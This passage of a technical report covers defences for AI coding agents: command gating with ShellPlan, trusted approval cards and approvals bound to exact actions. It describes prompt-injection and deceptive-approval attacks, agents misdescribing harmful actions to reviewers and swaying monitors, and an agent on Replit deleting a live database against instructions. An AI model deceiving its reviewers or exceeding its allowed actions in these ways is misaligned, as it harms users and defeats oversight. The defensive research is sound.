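where *A* contains temporary settings for the command, *w*₀ is the program's name, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are its arguments, and *R* lists any files that supply its input or receive its output. The program's name has to appear literally in the text. Arguments may contain variables, wildcards or a smaller plan whose output becomes part of the argument. ShellPlan supports only part of the Bash language and refers everything else to a person.

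Suppose that an agent wants to count the lines in September's logs and sort the results:

```
wc -l logs/2026-09-* | sort -n
```

In simplified form, the plan would be:

```
pipe
  command 1   program: wc     arguments: -l, logs/2026-09-*
  command 2   program: sort   arguments: -n
```

In the second step, ShellPlan checks every command in the plan, including any nested inside an argument. The policy must permit the program it runs, and the command may change only harmless settings, such as the language or time zone. Under a read-only policy, the command must not send its output to a file. ShellPlan rejects general interpreters such as Python, because their arguments can contain whole programs.

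For 20 common utilities, ShellPlan also has a specification that lists the permitted options and the number of file names the program may receive. A command that uses an unlisted option goes to a person for review. This is safer than listing the dangerous options, because any dangerous option left off that list would be allowed. The version-control program Git needs an additional check because a project's settings can make Git start other programs. ShellPlan inspects those settings before it runs any Git command.

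In the third step, ShellPlan replaces the wildcard with the matching file names and checks the arguments again, because a file name can look like an option. It then starts both programs through `execve`. ShellPlan also rechecks any output file when opening it, since its path may have changed in the meantime.

A single reading of the command is necessary because any difference between two readings can hide an action from the checker. The specifications are also essential. An early prototype read the command only once but did not model the programs' options, and it still allowed 32 of the 55 harmful commands.

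ShellPlan also does not replace materialisation, because a plan keeps its wildcards until it runs. Under the read-only policy used in most of the tests, ShellPlan would refer the log deletion to a person because the policy does not permit `rm`.

### What the theorems guarantee

Li states two theorems about ShellPlan. The *single-interpretation theorem* covers any command text *s* and any policy:

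- If ShellPlan cannot compile *s*, or if the plan fails the check, ShellPlan starts none of its commands and opens none of its input or output files. It may run only a fixed set of read-only test commands, which it uses to check such things as Git settings.
- If the plan passes, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either one of those test commands or a command in the plan that has also passed the checks at run time. ShellPlan never passes any part of *s* to a shell.

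The proof uses induction on the depth of the plan. ShellPlan's code starts a command from the plan only after the run-time checks, and a plan nested inside an argument is always shallower than the plan around it. So if the theorem holds for every shallower plan, it also holds for the deeper one. Li has published a sketch of the proof and promises the full version after the vendors' disclosure period.

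This theorem does not establish that an approved command is harmless, since a permitted program might start a shell of its own. The *effect-containment theorem* addresses this, but it requires two assumptions:

- **Trusted surroundings:** the attacker controls only the text that the agent reads and the files in the project folder. The computer's other programs and settings are trustworthy.
- **Predictable programs:** each specified program interprets its options as its specification describes. When it receives permitted arguments, it writes no unexpected files and starts other programs only if the trusted settings tell it to.

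If every program in the plan has a specification, the theorem limits which processes can start and which files can change. The only files that can change are approved output files, temporary files used for sorting, and an index that Git updates.

The second assumption is weaker. A specification describes how a program interprets its arguments, but the program may interpret them differently when it runs, creating another parser differential. Li checked 1,213 options against the installed programs to see whether each option takes the next word as its value. The final version had no mismatches, but an earlier version had nine. A new release of one of these programs could introduce another mismatch.

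Differences between ShellPlan and Bash are less serious because Bash no longer runs the command. In one test, ShellPlan printed an empty value where Bash would have printed "hello world". An agent might draw a wrong conclusion from this output, but ShellPlan still ran only what it had checked.

The theorems also cover only commands that go through ShellPlan. When Li connected it to Codex, Codex ran a program specified in the project's settings before the model had proposed anything. A gate on the agent's commands cannot stop the software that runs the agent from starting programs.

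### Results against attacks

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 harmful commands in Li's six test collections. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because 2,685 of the commands came from one collection of automatically altered commands, and many probably test the same weakness. Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests. Two rounds of code review had previously found 14 security flaws in ShellPlan, and a third found an unusual case that remains unresolved.

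In a second experiment, ten language models each did nine attack tasks and ten benign tasks under each of four conditions: with no defence, with the coding agent Roo Code's checker, with a language model judging each command, and with ShellPlan.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 90) | Benign tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
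| Language model | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Zero successes in 90 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Without any specifications, the model-based guard blocked most attacks, but it let six through and took about six seconds per task. An attacker who found a command the guard accepted could try it again elsewhere.

### Checking structured actions

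Another approach is to check a structured record instead of shell text. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that receives an operation, its arguments and the resolved location of each file. An agent can submit this record directly, or a converter can produce it from a shell command. The converter does not guess about constructs it cannot fully interpret.

Jing ran 65 test commands with and without this gate. Twenty-five had effects outside the permitted area without the gate, but none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless commands.

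Structured actions can still be read in two ways. Jing found that two components interpreted the same field differently, so the gate gave opposite verdicts on one request depending on which component had produced the record. Because the system also had two conventions for quotation marks, it could fail to split a command at a semicolon inside quotes and leave the part after it unchecked. A set of 313 test cases inherited from an earlier study had revealed neither problem.

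The gate scored 61 out of 61 on its main test table. To find out how much the tests could miss, Jing introduced 50 faults into the gate. The tests detected 46 of them, so they could have missed errors in the gate despite the perfect score.

### The cost of strict gates

ShellPlan's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks, 74 out of 100 compared with 93 without a defence. Most of the loss came from the four smaller models, which completed 33 of 40 tasks without ShellPlan and 18 with it. The six most capable models went from 60 of 60 to 56, because they were better at rewriting a refused command in a form that ShellPlan supports.

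The type of task also affected completion rates. In 40 of the 100 benign runs, the task deliberately called for shell features that ShellPlan does not support, and agents completed 25 of them. In the other 60, which used ordinary development tasks, agents completed 49 with ShellPlan, 50 with the model-based guard and 53 without a defence. No one was available to approve the commands that ShellPlan referred, so some of the tasks that failed in the experiment would in practice have interrupted the user instead.

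Such interruptions are common in real work. Li replayed 60 recorded sessions of coding agents and found that ShellPlan admitted 343 of 564 read-only steps (60.8%). It admitted none of the 108 steps from one agent because that agent began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan does not support. This restriction and one missing program accounted for 198 of the 221 refusals, so relatively small additions could remove most of them.

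A strict gate can interrupt people less often than some of its competitors. On a separate set of 161 read-only commands, ShellPlan referred 12 to a person, while the two strictest commercial checkers, which let through almost nothing harmful, referred 28 and 37. Four other, more permissive checkers referred at most six each, but they allowed between 12 and 53 of 316 commands that were not read-only, whereas ShellPlan allowed none of the 316.

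Restricting the whole computer has drawbacks too. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under strict limits on network access, file changes and user privileges. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents learned of them only when an operation failed. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest increase in cost, because it kept working. Seven of the tasks had no solution within the limits.

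Vendors face the same choice when they set defaults. Help Net Security's *Prismor* (2026) describes an open-source checker for coding agents. Its setting for ordinary development scores 31% for coverage and 9% for "friction", while one that cuts off the shell and network scores 100% and 90%. These are the project's own scores, not measurements of users' work, but they suggest why people leave strict settings off.

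Accepting these drawbacks still does not protect against programs whose behaviour no specification can describe, such as a project's tests. When Li's policy also permitted pytest, a test runner, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted had effects outside the policy, and all 44 were test runs. Under the same policy, Codex's checker admitted 390 commands, 46 of which had effects outside it, so ShellPlan's advantage almost disappeared. An owner who lets an agent run tests without approving each run therefore needs to sandbox them, and no approval should be able to switch the sandbox off.

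## What the reviewer is shown

ShellPlan runs exactly the command it has checked, but it refers many commands to a person, who sees only the words and buttons that a program produces from the stored bytes. If the screen is wrong, the runtime can execute exactly the action it stored and still do something the user did not agree to.

### What you see is what you sign

Designers of electronic signatures faced this problem in the 1990s. In 1998 Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase *what you see is what you sign* for a requirement for legally binding signatures. Nobody should be able to change how a signed document reads, and the document should contain nothing hidden that appears only after signing.

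A digital signature alone cannot ensure that what is reviewed is what is executed. A word-processor file may contain a small program that displays a price of €500 on the day of signing and €5,000 a month later. The file's bytes stay the same, so the signature remains valid.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, say the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits, never the bits themselves. They are right about the bits, so the signer has to rely on the program that produces the representation. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, propose a method that works directly only for plain ASCII text. Scheibelhofer, in *What You See Is What You Sign*, keeps the richer XML format and tries to make its display trustworthy, partly by signing the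 style sheets that control how a document looks.

A display can fail the user in three ways. In the log deletion they would look like this:

- **False:** the screen lists three September logs, but the call also names the `data` folder.
- **Incomplete:** the screen shows "Delete 3 files" without their paths.
- **Unreadable:** the screen shows the whole call, but as a block of JSON that the user does not understand or a list too long to check.

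According to *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, people who use Estonia's electronic signatures through a browser cannot verify what they are signing, because the website supplies only a digest of the document. This practice, known as *blind signing*, is convenient but does not protect signers against a website that substitutes a different document.

Adding missing details to a display can make it unreadable, while shortening it can make it incomplete. Neither change corrects a false display, which has to be replaced with one produced by a more trustworthy program.

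### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.4 to 1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet that a program on the network controlled. Several employees had to sign each transaction with their own signing devices. They prepared and reviewed the transactions on a web page belonging to another company, Safe. The theft went as follows:

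1. The attackers took over the computer of a Safe developer and altered the script behind the web page. The new script targeted Bybit's wallet, so other customers noticed nothing.
2. Bybit's employees prepared a routine transfer to a wallet that the company used for daily business. The page showed the transfer they expected.
3. When they signed, the script sent a different transaction to their devices.
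4. The devices showed technical data instead of a readable description, and the employees confirmed.
5. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet. The attackers then emptied the wallet without needing any more signatures.

The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The signatures were genuine and covered exactly the transaction that the network executed, so comparing the digests of the signed and executed transactions would have shown no difference. Requiring several signers did not help either, because they all relied on the same altered page.

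The page was false and the devices' displays were unreadable, so the employees had no good way to discover the substitution from either. Improving the devices to show only the function's name might not have been enough, because the attackers had named their function `transfer`, the expected word. The danger was in another field, which was set to 1 instead of 0 and made the wallet run the attackers' code with the wallet's own powers.

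An employee could have caught the substitution by computing the expected digest on a separate computer and comparing it with the one on the device. This takes discipline when nearly every transfer is legitimate. The substitution would have been much easier for employees to catch if the device had decoded the whole transaction and warned about that one field.

### Trojan Source

A display can also mislead when nobody has altered the program that produces it. *Trojan Source* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, shows that programmers reviewing source code can see something different from what the compiler reads.

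Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so Unicode includes invisible characters that change the direction of text on the screen. Many programming languages allow these characters inside comments, which the compiler ignores. An attacker can use them to rearrange a line on the screen. A reviewer might see this:

```
/* keep logs that we still need */ if (logs_unneeded)
    delete_logs();
```

The deletion appears to depend on a check. But in the file itself, the check comes before the end of the comment:

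```
/* if (logs_unneeded) keep logs that we still need */
    delete_logs();
```

The compiler therefore ignores the check and always deletes the logs. The attack worked in languages including C, Java, JavaScript, Python, Go and Rust. GitHub and several compilers have since added warnings about such characters.

The reviewed file and the compiled file have the same bytes and digest. An approval screen for an agent has the same weakness if it prints the agent's text unchanged. Kodathala and colleagues found this weakness in the software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The protocol lets a tool server ask the user a question through a form. In their test, the kit delivered a message full of blank and direction-changing characters exactly as the server had written it. The agent OpenClaw handles such characters better by replacing them with visible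 codes on its approval card.

### What people check before they sign

Even an accurate display helps only if people can interpret it. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) studied cryptocurrency wallet users, who regularly approve requests that resemble an agent's tool calls.

In a survey of 50 people, most of them experienced, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient. Respondents rarely examined the network or the expiry time. 64% said they trusted familiar wallets or brands, while only 32% relied on contract data they could verify. Bybit's employees saw a familiar page showing a plausible amount and recipient, so these habits would not have protected them.

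Qin and Duan then showed 30 people simulated requests and asked whether they would sign each one. The participants rated the risk of each request and their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5.

| Request | Would sign (of 30) | Perceived risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to spend a normal amount | 13 | 2.93 | 3.97 |
| Permission to spend an unlimited amount | 12 | 4.33 | 3.93 |
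| Suspicious contract | 13 | 2.90 | 3.77 |
| Phishing request | 12 | 3.10 | 3.80 |

The participants were as willing to sign the suspicious contract as the normal spending request, and they thought the two were about equally risky. They recognised the danger of unlimited spending, yet 12 would still have signed. They were about as confident with the dangerous requests as with the normal one, so a user who feels sure may not have understood the screen.

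In the main experiment, with 128 participants, one group used an ordinary wallet screen and the other used a prototype that translated each request into plain language with warnings. The prototype group identified risky requests more accurately and reported a lower mental workload. This is encouraging for approval cards in general, but the prototype has to interpret each request correctly, and a plain-language translation of the wrong transaction would have made the Bybit theft easier.

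### Building the card from the action

In *trusted rendering*, code that the agent cannot influence produces the display from the canonical action. The agent can still propose a harmful action, but it can no longer describe that action as something else.

In many products, according to *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026), the agent writes the summary that the user approves, so an attacker who controls the agent can describe a harmful command as harmless. The security company Checkmarx reported such attacks in 2025 and called them "Lies-in-the-Loop". The vendors it notified classed the attacks as outside the threats they defend against. However, Weng's description of current agents is too sweeping, because Wang and colleagues found products that show the actual command or the changed lines of a file.

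In several recent designs, the reviewer sees a description that the agent did not write. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the tool, the file and the recipient as the monitor recorded them, and repeating the user's original restriction word for word so that the user does not have to remember it. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, the program that controls access writes the confirmation, and only the exact word "CONFIRM" counts as approval. If the agent asks why a customer wants to cancel a booking, the customer's answer supplies a missing fact but does not authorise the cancellation.

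The contents of the card matter as much as who writes it. A course slide from UT Austin argues that showing the reviewer "Approve deployment" is not enough. In its example of publishing a make-up quiz, the user sees the course, the student, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, and the conditions that must hold, such as nobody having attempted the quiz yet.

### A card for the log deletion

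The runtime already has a complete canonical action for the log deletion, so it can produce a card like this:

```
DELETE 3 FILES from the web server (production)

  "/srv/app/logs/2026-09-01.log"        418,204 bytes
  "/srv/app/logs/2026-09-11.log"        397,551 bytes
  "/srv/app/logs/2026-09-21.log"     26,880,914 bytes
     NOTE: 64 times as large as the next largest file

Your rule: "Delete nothing outside /srv/app/logs"
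     All 3 files are inside this folder.

Settings of the tool delete_files
     recursive = false                  (yes/no)
     max_bytes = 30000000               (number)

UNVERIFIED TEXT FROM THE AGENT
     "Removing last month's logs, as you asked."

[ REFUSE ]                          [ DELETE 3 FILES ]
```

The runtime computes everything the reviewer sees except the agent's sentence. It can generate the note about the third file from the recorded sizes, without interpreting the file's contents. The file digests do not appear because a reviewer cannot usefully compare 64 characters by eye, and the executor checks them anyway.

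Kodathala and colleagues give the settings their own part of the card because some tools let the agent choose field names. If the agent could place a field called "Verified" beside the runtime's own notes, the user might mistake the agent's claim for a check by the runtime. The card also lists every recipient, account, path and web address in its title, and flags any call that passes code directly to an interpreter such as Python.

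The agent's sentence can still be useful. If the agent wrote "Removing August's logs" above a list of September files, the user would know something had gone wrong. But the sentence should never be the user's only source of information about what the action does, so the card labels it as unverified.

### Making different actions look different

Let *R* be the program that turns a canonical action into a card. For any two actions *a* and *b*, it should satisfy

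if *R*(*a*) = *R*(*b*), then *a* = *b*.

Two different actions must never produce the same card. Otherwise, a user could approve a card correctly and still not know which action would run. Kodathala and colleagues showed that this can happen with the Model Context Protocol's forms. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced byte-identical requests, and both payments went through after the approver accepted.

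Small details of layout help satisfy the condition. Quotation marks reveal the space at the end of the file name `"2026-09-01.log "`. Showing a value's type distinguishes the setting `true` from the word "true". The card can replace invisible characters with codes and mark letters from an unexpected alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а" in a folder called `data`.

Two cards can satisfy the condition and still look the same to a hurried reader. Payments to accounts 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 produce cards that differ only in the last of sixteen digits. The card could also show the account owner's name, provided the runtime gets it from the bank. It could also mark a recipient the user has never paid before.

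Very long actions are harder to show. A card that listed 30,000 files would be complete, but nobody would read it. Kodathala and colleagues shorten long values, add a warning and let the user expand the text. For the deletion, the runtime could compare the list with the folder, then state that the list contains exactly the files in `logs` whose names begin with `2026-09-`. It could then show the unusual files separately and keep the complete list one click away. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that users may rely too heavily on a summary they cannot verify, and argues that summaries should be easy to check.

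### A display that the agent cannot reach

Showing the reviewer accurate text does not help if the agent can draw over it or press the approval button itself. The classical remedy is a *trusted path*, a connection between the user and trusted code that other programs cannot imitate or interrupt. Banks use this idea when they give customers a small device that shows payment details, because malware may control the customer's computer.

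The path from an agent's approval prompt to the user is weakest in a terminal, where the prompt may share a window with the agent's output. A browser can show the approval card in its own frame, outside the web page. Kodathala and colleagues send the card to the user's phone, but in their experiments a trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated approver. The other three differed only because the phone version also let users approve similar actions in advance.

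None of the experiments attacked the computer's display, so they do not show that a second device is useless. The phone protects against an attacker who controls the whole computer, and its signature can serve as a record for outsiders.

The phone isn't a complete defence either. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove properties of their design. One assumption is that the page on the phone shows the card for the action it asks the phone to sign. When they removed this assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the page shows one card and gets a signature for a different action. Essentially the same thing happened at Bybit, so whoever runs the approval page has to protect its script as carefully as the signing keys.

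### Marking what the analyser cannot explain

A shell command such as `./cleanup.sh` may hide its effects in a file or in encoded text. Weng addresses this in a definition of *consent integrity*, which has four conditions:

1. A trusted program computes the display from the real action and ignores the agent's account of it.
2. The display shows every fact that matters for security, such as network access, reading passwords or irreversible deletion.
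3. The agent can neither alter the display nor answer the prompt.
4. No other action runs with the user's consent.

No analyser can meet the second condition for every program, so Weng adopts a weaker version, which requires the display to include every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser cannot classify an action, the display marks it "uninspectable" or high-risk so that an unexplained command does not look safe to the user.

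Weng's prototype decodes hidden text in a command, reads any local script that the command starts, and tracks files from the internet. It lets a command through without a prompt if it finds nothing dangerous and the program is on a list of trusted tools. Weng tested it on two public collections that other people had assembled, one of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs and the other of normal commands.

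| Result | Abusive commands (1,330) | Normal commands (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a specific warning | 30% | 9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 60% | 87% |
| No prompt | 10% | 4% |

All the abusive commands that passed without a prompt used programs on the trusted list. A shorter list would catch more of them but interrupt even more normal work. Weng thinks a program that analyses only commands at the boundary cannot avoid this trade-off.

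The comparison also shows that a user could learn little from the word "uninspectable". It appeared more often on normal commands than on abusive ones, largely because the normal collection covers thousands of programs that the prototype does not recognize. Users would probably learn to ignore it. The specific warnings were more informative, since they appeared more than three times as often on abusive commands as on normal ones.

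The prototype explained or flagged all 22 attacks that Weng had designed. An earlier version also scored perfectly on Weng's own tests but missed common abuses, so the public collections are better evidence. The prototype does not implement the protected display or force every action through the analyser. It therefore tests whether a program can describe commands accurately, but not whether users can rely on the complete system.

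### An approval card in a browser

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use websites. In one example, the user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but pressing it submits a form with hidden fields that transfer 5,000 to an attacker. A confirmation that copies the button's label would ask the user to approve saving a draft.

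Their browser ignores the label and reads the operation, destination, recipient and amount from the form itself. It shows these in its own frame, with "Deny" as the default. It adds a warning if the user never named the recipient or amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to change something.

The test suite contained 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Five language models, most of them fairly old, produced 293 usable trials.

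| Approval step | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Card based on the form | 0% | 78% |

Asking for confirmation did little good when the attacker could influence the question. The zero result is less impressive because a simple program played the user and refused every action that carried a warning. Much of the protection therefore depends on warnings that a real user might overlook or dismiss. The browser stopped one attack without relying on a warning. The page showed the right recipient for approval and replaced it afterwards, and the browser caught the change by comparing the outgoing request with what the user had approved.

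The card may also be incomplete. The published procedure stores only one recipient, so if a form had two recipient fields, the second would replace the first. The design by Kodathala and colleagues avoids this by listing every recipient in the title.

### Measuring the benefit of a trusted card

Kodathala and colleagues measured more precisely what a trusted card contributes. Their attacks hid, disguised or misdescribed the harmful part of an action, or changed the action after approval. One experiment tested 609 pairings of a user's task with a malicious request. In each, the agent asked for approval to carry out the malicious request while claiming to perform the user's task.

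| Simulated approver | Agent's description | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what is shown with the task | 54% | 3% | Not reported |
| Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The percentages are shares of successful attacks. The remaining 3% came from actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The approver who compares everything never overlooks a difference, so its result is the best possible case. The card gave no protection to an approver who believed the agent's explanation. Real users presumably fall between these two, but the experiment cannot show where. Hiding the explanation until users ask for it seems a sensible precaution.

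Leaving details off the card also let more attacks succeed. A third simulated approver looked at the main fields and sometimes missed differences. When the card showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full card.

The second experiment used 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 *harmless near misses* (legitimate requests that resemble attacks). The models saw the agent's description, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, or the card alone. They made 6,120 decisions in total.

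The models refused 30% of the attacks when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the trusted card, and every model improved. In one example, the agent added a hidden recipient to an email and left that person out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when they saw the card, but none when they saw the description. Most of these mistakes came from a flaw in the test material, which contained placeholders instead of real messages. The card displayed the placeholders, and in 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, the model objected that the agent was sending one. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

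The same flaw might have inflated the catch rate, since a model could have refused an attack because it contained a placeholder. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a failure, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks. However, the researchers used a small set of examples and wrote them all by hand.

No people took part in either experiment, so the increase from 30% to 98% applies only to language models. Models read every field each time, while Qin and Duan's participants mostly checked the amount and the recipient. A person with the same card would probably catch fewer attacks than a model would.

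### What model reviewers read

The approvers in Codex and Claude Code both receive the agent's proposed action, so neither has to rely on a summary. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from Claude Code's approver.

In the experiment with 15 models, removing the agent's explanation changed at most 2 of each model's 34 decisions when the model had the trusted card. Anthropic's caution still makes sense, because the explanations in the experiment were short and appeared in a box labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent may argue its case through a long conversation. Kodathala and colleagues also cite a study in which agents' justifications led monitoring models to approve more violations.

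Research designs also tell the reviewer explicitly how to treat each piece of information. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), one version of the approver receives the user's messages, the commands that have already run and the exact next command. It must judge that command by what the command does and ignore how the agent describes the goal. It must decline if it cannot tell what the command does, for example because the command runs a script whose text the approver does not have. It can approve only the whole command as written, so it cannot edit the command and introduce a new mismatch between what is reviewed and what is executed.

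That approver would refuse `./cleanup.sh` even if the script only deletes September's logs. Weng's approach of reading the script and displaying its contents would let the approver judge many such commands instead of refusing them.

The approver in *Shall We Approve?* also receives a report of the command's effects. It is instructed to treat everything it receives as evidence and never to follow instructions found in a file or a tool's output. It should also not conclude that a command is safe merely because the report shows no network access. This approver receives shortened tool outputs, and Codex gives its own approver a shortened transcript. Shortening can leave an approver with the same kind of incomplete display that misleads people, so the runtime should always include the pending action in full and tell the approver where it has cut anything else.

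## Tying an approval to one exact action

An accurate approval card tells the user what an action would do, but the user's approval must also be *bound* to that exact action, so that it is valid for no other. If a runtime records only that the user approved a deletion in this session, a hijacked agent can use the approval to delete the `data` folder, even if the user approved deleting something else.

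### A bound approval step by step

Suppose that the agent has proposed deleting the three September logs, and the runtime has written the call in canonical JSON. A bound approval then works as follows:

1. The runtime stores the exact bytes of the canonical action where the agent cannot change them.
2. It computes the digest of those bytes and puts it in an approval record.
3. It shows the approver a card generated from the stored bytes. If the approver agrees, the approver's device signs the record.
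4. Before execution, the executor checks the signature and every field of the record, and computes the digest of the stored bytes again.
5. The executor marks the approval as used.
6. The executor runs the stored action.

With invented values, the record might look like this:

```
{ "action_sha256": "9c41...e07b",
  "approver":      "owner",
  "policy":        "v12",
  "executor":      "web-server",
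  "expires_at":    "2026-10-07T14:15:00Z",
  "nonce":         "b83f...52d0" }
```

A *nonce* is a random number that the system accepts only once. UT Austin's *Authorization you build* gives code for a similar record, which expires after 15 minutes.

In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent triggers the stored action by returning its reference number. If the agent also sends arguments whose digest differs from the approved one, the gateway runs nothing.

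Each field prevents a different misuse of the approval:

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the action | The agent gets approval for three logs and deletes the `data` folder |
| Approver | The deletion runs with the consent of a colleague who has no authority over the logs |
| Policy version | The deletion runs although the owner has since made a rule to keep logs for a year |
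| Expiry | The deletion runs in December, when the owner needs the logs for an investigation |
| Nonce | The deletion runs again after the owner has restored the files from a backup |
| Executor | The deletion runs on a backup server that has the same folders |

Kodathala and colleagues used the protocol checker Tamarin to test designs that lacked one of these protections. When approvals could be reused, only the single-use guarantee failed. When an approval named a session instead of an action, the single-use guarantee held, but the approval was no longer bound to one action. A system therefore needs both the digest and the nonce.

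The approver field also depends on how the system matches keys to users. If a user has not yet registered a key, a hijacked agent could register one in the user's name and approve its own actions. Kodathala and colleagues prevent this by requiring a one-time code to register the first key, delivered through a channel the agent cannot access.

### Other fields worth binding

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) binds an approval to seven fields: the person who gave permission, the agent, the session, the tool, a digest of the arguments, the permitted scope and the expiry time. The agent and session fields stop a second agent, or the same agent in a later conversation, from using the approval. The list has no nonce, which suits a standing permission, but an approval for a single deletion would also need a record of whether it had been used.

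Wang's design combines the fields with a secret key to produce a short code called an HMAC. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, because both tasks use the same key. An HMAC is therefore enough for a system that checks its own approvals, but it cannot prove to an outsider that the user approved something. A digital signature can prove this because the private key stays on the user's device.

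*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes more fields, including the purpose of the action, the source of the instruction and the number of agents that passed it on. An extra field is useful only if the executor has something reliable to compare it with. An executor can count the agents in a chain if each one identifies itself, but it cannot observe an agent's purpose, so if the agent supplies that field, the executor is again relying on the agent's description of itself.

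Systems also differ in what they do when the policy changes while an approval is pending. Fatmi's executor rejects an approval issued under an outdated policy. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) fixes the policy version when a workflow begins and uses that version for the final check. This makes it easy to reconstruct why an action was allowed, but a new rule against deleting logs might not stop a deletion that was already waiting. Irreversible actions are safer if the current policy must also permit them.

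### Using an approval only once

Checking that an approval is unused and marking it as used must be a single operation. Otherwise, two processes could both find the approval unused and run the deletion. UT Austin's code marks the nonce as used only after checking the expiry time and the digest, so a failed check does not use up a valid approval.

A failure during execution is harder to handle. Suppose that an executor marks a payment approval as used and sends the payment, but the connection breaks before the bank replies. The executor does not know whether the bank made the payment. It can respond in several ways:

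- *Agenra* keeps the approval marked as used even if the tool fails. The same approval can then never cause a second payment, but the user has to find out what happened before approving another one.
- A system that marks approvals only after success can try again, but it may pay twice.
- Bindschaedler and colleagues try again with an *idempotency key*, a fixed identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. They derive the key from the approval record, so every attempt uses the same one.

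The last option is best if the outside service supports it. If the service ignores the key, a retry can still produce a second payment.

Das marks the approval and calls the tool inside one "atomic" block, meaning that either both happen or neither does. A program can guarantee this for changes to its own database but not for a payment, because undoing a database entry does not bring the money back.

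### Why the agent must not hold the credentials

A bound approval is pointless if the agent can carry out the action without it. The agent in the log example could run under a user account that can read the log folder but not delete from it. A separate executor would have permission to delete the files, but would do so only with a valid approval.

Bindschaedler and colleagues write that, before people used agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub usually also held the login used to make it. With an agent, a person may review the change in one program while the agent holds the login in another, so the agent can make the change without waiting for approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials.

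In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a programming platform, erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although the user had repeatedly told it to leave the code unchanged. The user later restored the data. UT Austin notes that one credential gave access to both the development and the live systems, and that nobody saw the exact change before it ran.

The executor must also control every other route to the same effect, such as a shell or a web request. Das requires that each route either enforce the same check or be unable to produce the effect.

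The executor should also hold the stored action, because a merging error could allow the agent to submit a different copy with the right digest and have it accepted. If the agent could write to the store, it could replace the action, and only a later check could catch the change.

The secret key used to sign approvals also needs protection. Wang's protocol never gives the agent this key, but the prototype stores it in a file owned by the same user account that the agent runs under. An agent that found and read the file could create its own approvals.

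### The European rule for payments

The European Union already requires banks to bind approvals for many electronic payments. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 calls this *dynamic linking*. It applies when a bank has to verify a remote payment with strong customer authentication, which combines independent proofs of identity such as a password and a phone. The rule has four parts:

1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
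2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

If a customer approves a €500 payment to a landlord and malware then replaces the landlord's account with the attacker's, the bank must not accept the code from the original approval.

The rule does not require a particular technology. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions. The European Banking Authority explains that the code need not be computed on the payer's device, and that the link to the amount and payee can be made at any stage before the payer's final authorisation. The regulation also does not specify how to identify the payee, and the European Banking Authority says a bank can use the account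 number, for instance.

Amount and payee are usually the most important parts of a payment, but most agent actions have neither. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and changing any of them could cause harm. A digest of the complete action extends the principle of dynamic linking to every field.

The EU is replacing the law behind this rule with a new Payment Services Regulation, which PwC (2026) says will govern strong customer authentication. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected publication in the second half of 2026 and compliance from the first half of 2028. Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Article 5 therefore remains the relevant rule in October 2026.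 PwC expects most of the new technical standards 12 to 18 months after the Regulation enters into force, and their details could change how banks must implement the link.

### How agent runtimes bind approvals

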